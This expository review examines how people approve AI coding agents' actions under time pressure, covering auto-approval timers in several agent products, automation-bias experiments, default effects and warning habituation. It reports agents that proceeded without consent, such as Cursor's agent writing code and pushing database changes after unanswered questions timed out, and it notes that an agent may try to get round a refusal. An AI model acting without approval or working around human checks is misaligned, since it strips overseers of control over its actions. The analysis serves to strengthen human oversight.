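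Rosbach and colleagues counted a change of mind as harmful when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of a threshold of 25% tumour cells, but the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. That threshold matters for a common kind of DNA test. Harmful changes occurred in 19 of 280 estimates (7%) without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. With counts this small, the study could have missed a real increase of up to about four percentage points. The 7% rate also understates how often experts accepted bad advice when they received it, because the 280 estimates include those where the AI was right.

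The errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the true percentage instead of 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure makes bad advice more harmful even if people don't accept it more often. They may be right, but individual errors varied by around 20 points, and with 19 cases in each condition, the gap could easily be due to chance.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had earlier analysed what appears to be the same experiment. They expected the countdown to make experts rely more on their own beliefs, so that a mistaken expert would be more likely to accept an AI figure that repeated the mistake. The experts favoured such figures, but somewhat less under the countdown. One possible reason is that the AI's figure was on the screen from the start, while the expert's own estimate was two weeks old. Time pressure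 may have strengthened the experts' leaning towards whatever they saw first.

### Advice before or after one's own answer

Older experiments tested this possibility by changing when people saw the advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens using a list of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a valid but poorer one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer first, then saw it and could change their answer. A third group received a random mix of advice before answering, advice after answering and no advice.

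Time pressure came from two clocks, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds for each puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the clock turned red and ran into negative numbers, but nothing else happened. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. In the second, 316 people each worked either with or without the clocks throughout. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or not the best.

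| | Experiment 1, no clocks | Experiment 1, clocks | Experiment 2, no clocks | Experiment 2, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with the puzzle | 51% | 56% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 37% | 42% | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 59% | 65% | 50% | 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is the clearest evidence in these experiments that time pressure can make people accept more bad advice. The corresponding rise in the first experiment was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked against the clocks stayed fast after the clocks disappeared. This plausibly explains the difference, because the blocks without clocks were no longer a fair comparison. In the second experiment, the changes in the other two groups could have been chance, and one was in the opposite direction.

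The measure is also weak because it counts everybody who gave the AI's poor answer, including those who would have arrived at it alone. Hurried people make more mistakes of their own, and some of these will match the AI's. The pathology and face-matching experiments avoid this problem because they recorded each person's unaided answer.

Even at its worst, the extra reliance did little harm. In the second experiment, the average score of people who saw the advice with the puzzle fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 under time pressure, while their time per puzzle dropped from 76 seconds to 41. The average score of people with no advice fell from 0.66 to 0.51. If an approval system needed people to work against a deadline, these results would support giving them advice, provided it was usually right.

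Answering before seeing the advice took longer, at 55 seconds per puzzle under time pressure, and did not significantly raise accuracy overall, though it may help some people more than others. Participants who copied bad advice early in the session tended to keep copying it. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group, these participants solved 55% of the hard puzzles under time pressure when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer.

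In two laboratory experiments on luggage screening, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of a bag. When an automated aid gave its verdict before they looked, the shorter time hurt their performance just as it hurt people with no aid. When the verdict came after they had looked, the shorter time hurt only those with no aid. Each experiment tested only one order, so other differences between the two may have contributed. The results cover overall performance and don't show whether people accepted more of the aid's mistakes.

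Recording where people look can show how they use limited time. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave participants either 5 or 10 seconds per bag and had them uncover the X-ray image piece by piece with a mouse. This let the researchers measure how much of each bag a person had seen before deciding. Hua and colleagues cite a similar result from medical imaging, where people with a decision aid searched less of the X-ray under time pressure. The same method would suit approval prompts, since software can easily record whether a reviewer opened the script behind a command.

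Searching less can improve performance if the aid is reliable enough. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises work by Rice and Keller from 2009, in which people with ample time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid and matched or beat its performance. But in experiments with a simulated drone, the extra dependence made performance worse when the aid was unreliable.

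Hurry can also make people follow advice less. Swaroop and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues shortened two stages of the decision separately. Less time to reconsider after the AI's advice usually lowered people's reliance on it, while less time to look before their first answer did not consistently raise it. This fits the drift-diffusion model well, because someone who has just given an answer leans towards it, and a short deadline leaves little time for advice to change their mind. Relying less on the AI doesn't make people better judges, because they may ignore good advice as readily as bad.

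### Fake hotel reviews

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) separates accepting good advice from resisting bad advice more clearly than most experiments do. Its 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's opinion, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The AI was wrong half the time. In one condition, participants earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. They rushed more than they needed to, averaging about 20 seconds, compared with 30 when there was no limit.

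Some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's advice, either highlighted words or a short text written by ChatGPT. Under the time limit, people who saw explanations became worse at both resisting wrong advice and accepting right advice. Both declines were significant for the ChatGPT texts. Without explanations, the limit barely changed how often people accepted right advice, but they resisted wrong advice less often.

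Haduong and Smith conclude that stressed participants relied more heavily on the AI, and one participant described doing so. But people who only relied on it more would also have taken more of the right advice. The results fit better with a general loss of the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Time pressure also raises both kinds of error in the drift-diffusion example.

Haduong and Smith had ChatGPT explain why a review was genuine or why it was fake. It could argue either way about the same review, so a fluent explanation was no evidence that the AI was right. An agent's description of its own command may be just as fluent and uninformative, and a hurried reviewer has less time to compare it with the command itself.

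In a separate condition, participants lost 80 cents for every wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first judgement, but their accuracy barely changed. People without help identify fake hotel reviews only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance, so reading more carefully may not have helped much. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how larger penalties for mistakes would affect decisions when the danger is easy to see.

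### Pilots who gave consent

The closest older counterpart to an approval prompt is management by consent in aviation, where an automated system proposes an action and carries it out only if the pilot agrees. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents each while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that a pilot should have noticed before consenting. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead.

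Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish conflicts over goals from conflicts over how the automation carries them out. For example, an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one creates a conflict over the goal. In a conflict over execution, the instruction is sensible, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unwanted way. Pilots were particularly bad at detecting conflicts over execution, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

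Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how the flight computer on some aircraft deletes all the altitude restrictions for the descent when the pilot selects a different landing runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to follow the restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they check the instruments that would confirm what they asked for. A developer who approves a command to remove duplicate files may similarly check that the duplicates are gone and overlook what else the command deleted.

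Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study, probably the same experiment, in which time pressure significantly reduced pilots' ability to detect problems. With some displays, the flight computer loaded the controller's instructions automatically. This saved the pilots work but made them less likely to notice the error in an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some of them looked for a fault in the autopilot instead of questioning the instruction. Typing in an altitude by hand is tedious, but it gives the pilot a chance to compare it with the current one.

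Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, but so did pilots with low trust in the automation. Too much trust in the machine therefore doesn't fully explain such errors, and distrust alone was evidently not enough for pilots to know where to look. Olson attributes the failures mainly to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do and to its poor feedback about its goals and actions. Both problems get worse when time is short, and a general warning to be more sceptical would not fix either.

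These results are more persuasive for agent approval than their age suggests, for two reasons. The participants were professionals doing a familiar task, and they were judging actions, not labels. They also had good reason to be alert, since each descent contained a conflict and anyone who noticed one could expect more. People approving an agent's requests have less reason to be alert, because harmful requests are far rarer.

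### Taking advice and giving permission

Most of the other experiments asked participants to judge a fact. In the face-matching experiments, answering "same" took no more effort than answering "different", and the experiment moved on either way. But refusing an agent's action delays the work, which gives a hurried reviewer a reason to lean towards approval. In this respect, the experiments may understate the effect of a deadline on approvals.

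Conversely, someone guarding a company's main database may refuse anything they can't check in time, in which case a short deadline would mostly produce false refusals. Whether people lean toward approving or refusing probably depends on who bears the loss and how often past requests turned out to be harmful. None of these experiments measured this tendency in people approving agents' actions.

Harmful requests are rare, which further limits the comparison. The hotel reviewers received wrong advice half the time, and the alien doctors received wrong or second-best advice about 40% of the time. Even the facial recognition system was wrong on about one pair in 13. A developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears, so these results may overstate how closely people read in ordinary work.

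Asking for the person's own judgement first is also harder in practice when the proposal is a command. A screener can inspect a bag before seeing the machine's assessment, but a developer has to see the command to judge it. The harness could still withhold the parts that resemble advice, such as the agent's description or a classifier's risk rating, until the developer has given a provisional answer. The luggage and puzzle experiments give this idea some support, but it would slow each approval, and developers may resent the extra step if the agent is waiting.

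All of these experiments studied time pressure on its own. The pathologists could still answer after the countdown, the hotel reviewers only lost a bonus, and the clock in the puzzle experiments kept counting. Some agent products act if the person hasn't responded when a timer runs out, but the machine did not do this in any of these three cases. Except for the pilots, participants also had nothing else to do, whereas an approval prompt often interrupts other work.

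Queued approval would remove the clock, which the second puzzle experiment suggests could help people resist bad advice. But in the first experiment, participants who had learned to work fast stayed fast after the clocks were gone, so developers who have spent months clearing blocking prompts might go through a queue just as quickly.

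## Timers that answer for the reviewer in Devin, Jules and Cursor

In most of the experiments on time pressure, little happened when the time ran out, but some coding agents treat a missed deadline as an answer. Devin, an agent made by Cognition, writes a plan before it starts coding. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, as it stood in December 2026, Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback and then starts work, even if the developer hasn't responded.

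### Plans that start by themselves

Devin's users can change this behaviour in the settings. They can also stop the timer by clicking "Wait for my approval", which Cognition recommends for complex tasks. The plans often include code snippets and links into the project so that the user can check what Devin found, but thirty seconds leaves little time for that. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would get through about 120 words without opening any links. The timer is better suited to glancing at the plan and deciding whether to stop the clock and read it properly.

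Jules, Google's coding agent, also presents a plan before it writes code. In December 2026, Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* said that if users navigate away, Jules will eventually approve the plan on a timer, so "there is no need to babysit". Google doesn't say how long the timer is. Users who want more say can choose a mode, introduced in Google's *Interactive Plan* (August 2025), in which Jules asks clarifying questions and works out the plan with them.

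Google has since added a second agent to Jules to review plans that no person has to approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this agent, which criticises and refines the plans before Jules runs any code, reduced task failure rates by 9.5%. That should help people who walk away, but a task can succeed and still do harm, for example if the plan was to delete the wrong database table.

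### Cursor's skipped questions

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has repeatedly misreported users' silence to the agent. In February 2026, a user described a typical case in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*. The agent was in Plan mode, where it should not edit anything, and asked questions about its plan. When the questions timed out, it implemented the plan and tried to push the database changes. Cursor's staff called this a known issue and suggested answering before the timeout.

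Baillie (2026), in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, tested an April build by leaving eight sets of questions unanswered. Each time, the agent received a message that the user had skipped the questions and that it should continue with the information it had. The delays ranged from 18 minutes to more than three hours, though an earlier overnight case took 44 seconds. One message went out while Baillie was still typing an answer. Clicking "Skip" produces the same message, so the agent can't tell whether the user chose to skip the questions or just hadn't answered them.

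Cursor's staff traced the fault to dropped connections, which left a pending question with an empty answer that the software treated as a skip. But in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, another company reply called the timeout a default chosen to suit most users, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour was intended. In June, staff told the user who posted *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that recent builds no longer skipped questions. The user then left three more questions open, and all three timed out. Staff later told Baillie that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting, even if the connection drops.

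Cursor's requests to switch modes still have a deadline, which is 15 seconds according to a staff reply in *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread about version 3.14.7. If the time runs out while the user is in another program, Cursor reports to the agent that the user rejected the switch. Notifications can alert the user but don't extend the deadline.

Whether it is cautious to refuse an unanswered request depends here on what the agent asked to do. In *Switch Timer is useless*, a user of version 3.12.17 had told the agent to start work, but the agent's request to leave Plan mode expired. The agent then received an instruction not to try again and remained unable to edit code, which was annoying but safe. When an agent asks to *enter* Plan mode, refusing by default removes a precaution. In *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing*, about a February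 build, a user ignored such a request and the agent went ahead with the task without planning first.

### Sixty seconds in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's permission prompts wait indefinitely, but for a short time in July 2026 its questions to users timed out by default. According to the website nocode.tech, Anthropic shipped a version on 1 July in which the agent answered its own question if the user didn't respond within 60 seconds, and didn't announce the change. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a developer recalls watching this happen three times before looking for the cause. Two versions later, Anthropic announced that question dialogs no longer continue by default. Users can still choose a timeout of one, five or ten minutes.

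Thariq, the engineer who built the question tool, apologised on the forum Hacker News and explained that questions had been blocking long jobs unexpectedly. One commenter described returning to a project that should have run for hours and finding that Claude had asked a question near the start. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, recommends the timer to people with this problem. Thariq also wrote that the tool was never really intended as a safety gate, though some users had come to treat it as one. Their view is understandable, because if an agent asks whether to keep old customer records, the answer may decide whether it deletes them.

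OpenAI's Codex has a similar timer. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, explains that a request for input can include a time limit, after which the software may resolve the question itself. Mercer's first suggested fix is to instruct Codex to leave the limit out, so the agent has some control over how long its own question stays open. A request for a setting to turn this off was still open at the end of July.

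| Product | What the agent asks for | What happens without an answer | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Feedback on a plan | Proceeds after 30 seconds, unless the user changes this | December 2026 |
| Jules | Approval of a plan | Approves on a timer if the user leaves | December 2026 |
| Cursor | An answer to a question | Waits; earlier builds could continue as if the user had skipped it | Version 3.10 |
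| Cursor | A change of mode | Counts as a rejection after 15 seconds | Version 3.14.7 |
| Claude Code | An answer to a question | Waits, unless the user sets a timeout | July 2026 |
| Codex | An answer to a question | May continue after 60 seconds if the request has a time limit | 31 July 2026 |

### Harnesses that wait and a standard that refuses

Timers seem less common for requests to approve a specific action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, November 2026) draws on building one harness and manually testing ten others. Joshi saw how five of the ten handle an unanswered approval request, and four of those wait indefinitely. This is only a rough indication, because Joshi didn't record versions or dates and describes the comparison as recollection.

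Joshi argues that a running harness should never answer an approval request for the person, though it can send one reminder. But when an agent starts work on a schedule or at another agent's request, nobody may be there to answer, and the approval request may wait forever. In that case, Joshi would have the harness refuse the request at once and tell the agent that nobody is present. Joshi warns that an agent may look for a way around a refusal that doesn't give this reason.

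*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a standard for software that checks agents' actions before they run. If an action is waiting for a person's approval when the time runs out, the standard recommends refusing it. The rule is stricter for actions the system has deferred because it lacks the information to judge them, such as a change of login credentials outside the usual maintenance hours. The system must refuse these by default and must never run them because of a timeout.

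Errico also limits how many actions a session can hold. Once the limit is reached, the system refuses new ones, though actions that don't depend on a held one should normally proceed. The standard requires a record of how each deferred action ended, including by timeout. Cursor's agent would have needed a record that separates timeouts from user decisions to determine that its user had not skipped anything.

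### Organ donors and other defaults

Psychologists have studied how silence affects decisions mainly through defaults, the options that take effect unless people choose something else. The best-known example is organ donation. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) compared European countries where people are donors unless they object with countries where they have to sign up. In Austria, which presumes consent, 99.98% of people counted as consenting, compared with 12% in Germany, where people had to sign up.

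Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. One group imagined moving to a state where they would not be organ donors unless they changed their status, and 42% of them chose to become donors. In a second group, whose new state presumed consent, 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate. Presuming consent produced almost the same result as asking people directly, while requiring people to opt in roughly halved the rate.

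Everyone in the experiment answered the question, but Austria's 99.98% consent rate includes people who never thought about organ donation, because the law counts their silence as consent. Actual donations differed much less, since hospitals and often families still had a part in the decision. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations by about 16%. After an agent's timer runs out, there may be no such later check, as when the agent in Cursor tried to push its database changes.

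*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 77%. The results varied widely. Most studies found a positive effect, but several found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

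Publication bias, in which studies with positive results are more likely to be published, may inflate this average. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 400 measured effects of changes in how choices are presented. They found an average effect of 0.43 and a larger one for defaults. They saw signs of publication bias but concluded that the interventions worked.

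In *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues disagreed. Their correction reduced the average effect to 0.04, which would raise a share of 50% to only about 52%. But that average also covers reminders, labels and other information. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults. They also found that effects still varied, so some interventions may work even if the average one doesn't.

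The effect of a preselected "yes" in an approval prompt could therefore be much smaller than 0.68, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over from organ donation or consumer choices to agents' plans. This uncertainty matters less for a timer, because if nobody is at the desk and the software runs the plan after thirty seconds, the default determines every outcome.

### Why people keep the default

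Johnson and Goldstein offered three explanations for default effects, and each of them applies differently to a countdown.

The simplest explanation is effort, since keeping a default takes no work. In their experiment, changing it took only a mouse click, yet the answers differed widely, so effort can't be the whole explanation. Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that differences in effort did not account for the variation between studies. Objecting to an agent's plan on a timer takes more than a click, however, because the developer has to be there, notice the plan and understand it well enough to object before time runs out. In Devin, clicking "Wait for my approval" removes the deadline, but the developer still has to read the plan.

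People may also treat a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when they seemed to convey such a recommendation. A developer who sees that Devin will proceed in thirty seconds may infer that most plans are safe to run unread. Google comes close to recommending this by telling Jules's users not to babysit, whereas Cognition tells Devin's users that reviewing the plan is always helpful. This explanation applies only to people who know about the timer, so it can't account for what happened to Claude Code users who didn't know that their silence would count as an answer.

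Finally, a default can serve as a reference point, so that changing it feels like giving something up. Defaults that worked this way also had larger effects in the meta-analysis. Stopping a plan that is about to start may feel like losing progress, while approving one that is about to lapse may feel like taking on a new risk. This seems plausible for a developer who watches the countdown, but thirty seconds is little time to become attached to a plan, and none of these studies tested the idea on agents.

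All three explanations concern people who could have chosen differently. They don't apply to a developer who is at lunch when the timer expires, because that developer made no decision and so showed no bias towards approval. A longer timer might change the outcome, but a clearer explanation of the risks or a less prominent "yes" button would not.

An approval rate that counts expired timers as approvals mixes the default's influence on people's judgment with the software's rule for what happens when time runs out. An experiment could separate the two by changing the default from "run" to "refuse" and recording whether each person opened the plan. If the change also affected the answers of people who had read the plan, the default would be biasing their judgment. If it affected only what happened to unread plans, the difference would come entirely from the software's rule.

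### Consent and veto

Devin runs its plan unless somebody stops it before the timer ends, so the user has a veto rather than the management by consent that Olson and Sarter studied. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) places these arrangements next to each other on a ten-point scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. Clicking "Wait for my approval" moves Devin from level 6 to level 5.

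A harmful plan can run under a veto without anyone knowing it existed, whereas under consent somebody has to approve it, even if carelessly. A recorded approval also shows that the request reached someone, though not that they read the plan. If the time for a veto runs out, the reviewer may have read the plan and agreed, or may have been away.

People may approve by reflex if they have to click for every plan, which is a reasonable argument for letting work proceed unless a reviewer objects. Routine work then needs no clicks, so reviewers could save their attention for the few plans that look wrong. But they have to be present, know that a countdown is running and have enough time to read. Cursor's 15-second limit leaves little time to notice the countdown and read, especially for someone working in another window.

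### One hundred plans

Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, 5 of which are bad. The reviewer opens 60% of the plans before the timer runs out and is equally likely to open good and bad ones. They refuse 40% of the bad plans they open and none of the good ones.

The reviewer then opens three of the five bad plans on average, refusing 1.2 and approving 1.8. Two bad plans and 38 good ones remain unopened. If unopened plans run by default, 3.8 bad plans run in total. If they are refused by default, only the 1.8 bad plans the reviewer approved run, but 38 good plans stall.

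The third choice is to wait. If the reviewer later opens the other 40 plans and reads them as carefully as the first 60, they will refuse another 0.8 bad plans and approve 1.2, bringing the number of bad plans that run to 3.

| If nobody answers in time | Bad plans that run | Good plans affected | Share of bad plans stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 3.8 | None | 24% |
| Refuse | 1.8 | 38 refused | 64% |
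| Wait, and review everything later | 3.0 | 38 delayed | 40% |

The reviewer catches only 1.2 bad plans under both "run" and "refuse". "Refuse" looks much the best in the last column because the software also refuses every plan that nobody opened, which stops the other two bad ones. Anyone who measures an approval system should therefore count the bad plans that a person refused separately from those that expired. Otherwise, a company could raise its apparent catch rate by shortening the timer, although its reviewers would read even less.

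More careful reading can't catch bad plans that the reviewer never opens, either. If silence means "run" and the reviewer catches every bad plan they open, two bad plans still run. More time helps by letting the reviewer open more plans. If they opened 90% of the plans but still caught only 40% of the bad ones they opened, 3.2 bad plans would run instead of 3.8.

Compared with "run", refusal stops two more bad plans but also blocks 38 good ones. Refusal is therefore the better default only if a bad plan does more than 19 times as much damage as blocking a good one. If a blocked plan wastes ten minutes, the break-even damage is 190 minutes, or a little over three hours. With one bad plan in a thousand, the ratio rises to 999 and the break-even damage to about 166 hours. The reviewer's skill doesn't affect this comparison, which covers only plans that nobody opened.

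These numbers are invented, and the assumption about which plans people open is probably too simple. Developers may be more likely to open plans for complex or risky tasks, in which case the timer would approve mostly harmless ones. Or they may open the short, easy plans first and run out of time for the dangerous ones.

### When to run, refuse or wait

Letting an agent proceed when the reviewer hasn't replied is easiest to defend when a mistake mainly wastes the agent's time. Jules works on a copy of the project in a virtual machine, a separate simulated computer, so a misguided plan may produce only code that the developer throws away. Proceeding without a reply is much harder to defend if the plan can delete data, send messages or change a live system. The plan may also look harmless, so the harness would still need to ask again before such a step.

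Refusal is the better default for actions that people can't undo, jobs that run when nobody is available, and requests that have gone out of date. But 38 refused plans are a serious drawback, and people who keep finding their work blocked may turn approval off altogether. The harness should let them reopen an expired request instead of telling the agent never to try again. Refusal is the wrong default when the agent is asking to do something more cautious, such as write a plan first.

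Waiting is the best choice when the person will probably come back and the action can safely be delayed. The person's absence isn't treated as approval or rejection, and no good plan is lost. Waiting does delay the action, though a reminder can shorten the delay and the agent may have other work to do. But a reviewer who returns to 40 waiting plans may approve them all at once, in which case 3.8 bad plans run, the same number as if the timer had approved them.

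Waiting is also hard to implement, because a request has to survive dropped connections and restarts. Cursor's questions did not always survive dropped connections. Joshi describes a similar failure in which a harness that is shutting down answers "cancel" to an open request, and the agent treats this as the user's refusal. Joshi's remedy is to mark the request as expired when the user reopens the program and tell the agent that nobody refused it.

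## Security warnings seen again and again

Even when an approval request can wait indefinitely, the reviewer may have stopped noticing such requests. People were clicking through security warnings and cookie notices long before they had AI agents' actions to approve. Researchers have measured how people's responses to these messages change with repetition and tested ways to regain their attention.

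### Not seeing, being tired and not bothering

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes habituation as the simplest form of learning, which lets animals and people filter out whatever has not mattered before. Habituation is an involuntary loss of attention, so a habituated developer barely notices the permission prompt. A habit is instead an automatic action, such as pressing Enter to approve the prompt as soon as it appears.

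Fatigue is broader than habituation because a tired reviewer reads everything less well, including warnings they have never seen before. A reviewer can also reasonably decide not to read. If the last 500 prompts were harmless, the next one may not be worth twenty seconds. A reviewer who skips prompts for this reason would start reading again on learning of an attacker, whereas a habituated reviewer might try to read and still miss a change in the prompt.

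Habituation, fatigue and a sensible decision to stop reading all appear as quick approvals in the records, but they need different remedies. A new design might regain a habituated reviewer's attention, and a break might help a tired one, but neither gives a reviewer who decided to stop reading a reason to start again.

### Five days in a scanner, three weeks on the phone

Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people for half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Participants rated the severity of security warnings, half of which always looked the same while the other half changed colour, gained a symbol or moved. To separate habituation from fatigue, the researchers mixed in pictures of software that the participants had not seen before. Fatigue would have weakened the response to these new pictures too, so comparing them with the repeated warnings isolated the effect of repetition.

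Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. People's eyes also rested on fewer points, an average of 9.1 per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

People who look less at a warning may still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own phones. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and checked that they knew the list. The students saw about five permission warnings a day, 37% of which contained a forbidden permission.

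The students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of a rejection by 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one, so after 70 warnings the odds are about 15% of their starting value with the fixed design and 43% with the changing one.

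None of the risky apps did any harm, so the students may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that compliance dropped less with the changing warnings, even though ignoring those was just as harmless. That is a good argument that habituation was one cause, though students may also have reasoned that the warnings could be ignored. The analysis covers only risky apps, so it can't show whether the changing designs made people reject more safe apps.

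The same model suggests that a break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a rejection, though this estimate is imprecise. If breaks help, a queue could make habituation worse or better depending on how people use it. Clearing forty held requests in one sitting, for example, could make it worse because the reviewer gets no break from the repetition.

### Consent that resembles a licence agreement

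Habituation can also carry over from one kind of message to another that looks similar. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons stressing that the choice was voluntary both reduced consent, although research in social psychology had suggested that polite requests would increase it. Users consented more readily the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, presumably because years of such agreements had taught them to accept.

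The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts may already have been in the habit of dismissing similar dialog boxes, which could partly explain why they did badly even at the start of a session.

A prominent button can make unthinking consent more likely. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019), people who saw a default button in a cookie dialog agreed to more uses of their data than a control group did. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen and regretted it more often, so the extra consent doesn't seem to reflect what they wanted.

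### Most people turned back

People's responses to real browser warnings are more encouraging. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often they continued to the site anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site contains malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site imitates another to steal information | 9.1% | 18.0% |
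| The browser can't verify the secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the warnings in the first two rows were correct, so the share of people who turned back is close to a catch rate. That share ranged from 77% to 93%, which is strong evidence against the claim that people always ignore warnings. The catch rate in Anthropic's test was under 14%.

Connection warnings are harder to judge because many are false alarms. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a warning because they were misconfigured. A user who continues to such a site may be making the right decision.

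Differences in how browsers remember decisions also distort the comparison. Firefox could save an exception for a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt point out that someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times would therefore have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. *A Week to Remember* (2016), a field experiment with six policies for storing such decisions, explains that repeating a warning someone believes is false undermines trust in the browser, but remembering the decision forever can make one mistake permanent.

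Some of Chrome's data do suggest habituation. The most common connection error accounted for 56% of the warnings, and people continued past it 82% of the time. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and people continued past those 57% of the time. People clicked through about half of the warnings for the common error within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue. But a site with the common error shows it on every visit, so people might recognise the warning from a site they already trust.

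*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder and colleagues, 2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about their decisions just after real warnings appeared. Users' reasons varied and depended on the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, likewise used people's browsing history and a site's reputation to explain why they ignored malware warnings. In Harbach's *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, most of the 25,706 Chrome users surveyed gave a rational reason for how they answered websites' requests to use their location or send notifications.

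These surveys suggest that habituation doesn't explain every ignored warning, but they are also poor at detecting it. Vance and colleagues note that people may not realise they have habituated. Someone who barely looked at a warning can still give a sensible reason for dismissing it.

The setting also affects how often people continue past a warning. Akhawe and Felt measured a rate of 33% for Firefox warnings in real use, whereas 55% to 80% of participants continued in laboratory studies of similar warnings. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In a separate study of an Internet Explorer warning on a banking site, 53% of all participants continued, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Anthropic's testers were in a similarly artificial setting,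 so developers at work might catch more than the testers did.

### Making people look

If people miss the word that reveals a danger, a dialog can force them to look at it. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested this on 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game appeared to need new software, and an installation dialog named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". Some versions of the dialog only highlighted the name. Others disabled the install button until a few seconds had passed, or until the person had moved the mouse across the name or typed it out.

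In a separate experiment, 872 people repeatedly dismissed the same dialog, expecting to do so for five minutes. After a while, a line of text that had shown only their click count changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The last column of the table shows how many pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared. The other columns come from counts in the installation experiment.

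| Design | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the real one | Noticed the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 39% | 37% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 61% | 35% | 15% |
| Move the mouse across the text | 64% | 44% | 58% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 69% | 40% | 59% |
| Type out the text | 68% | 40% | 73% |

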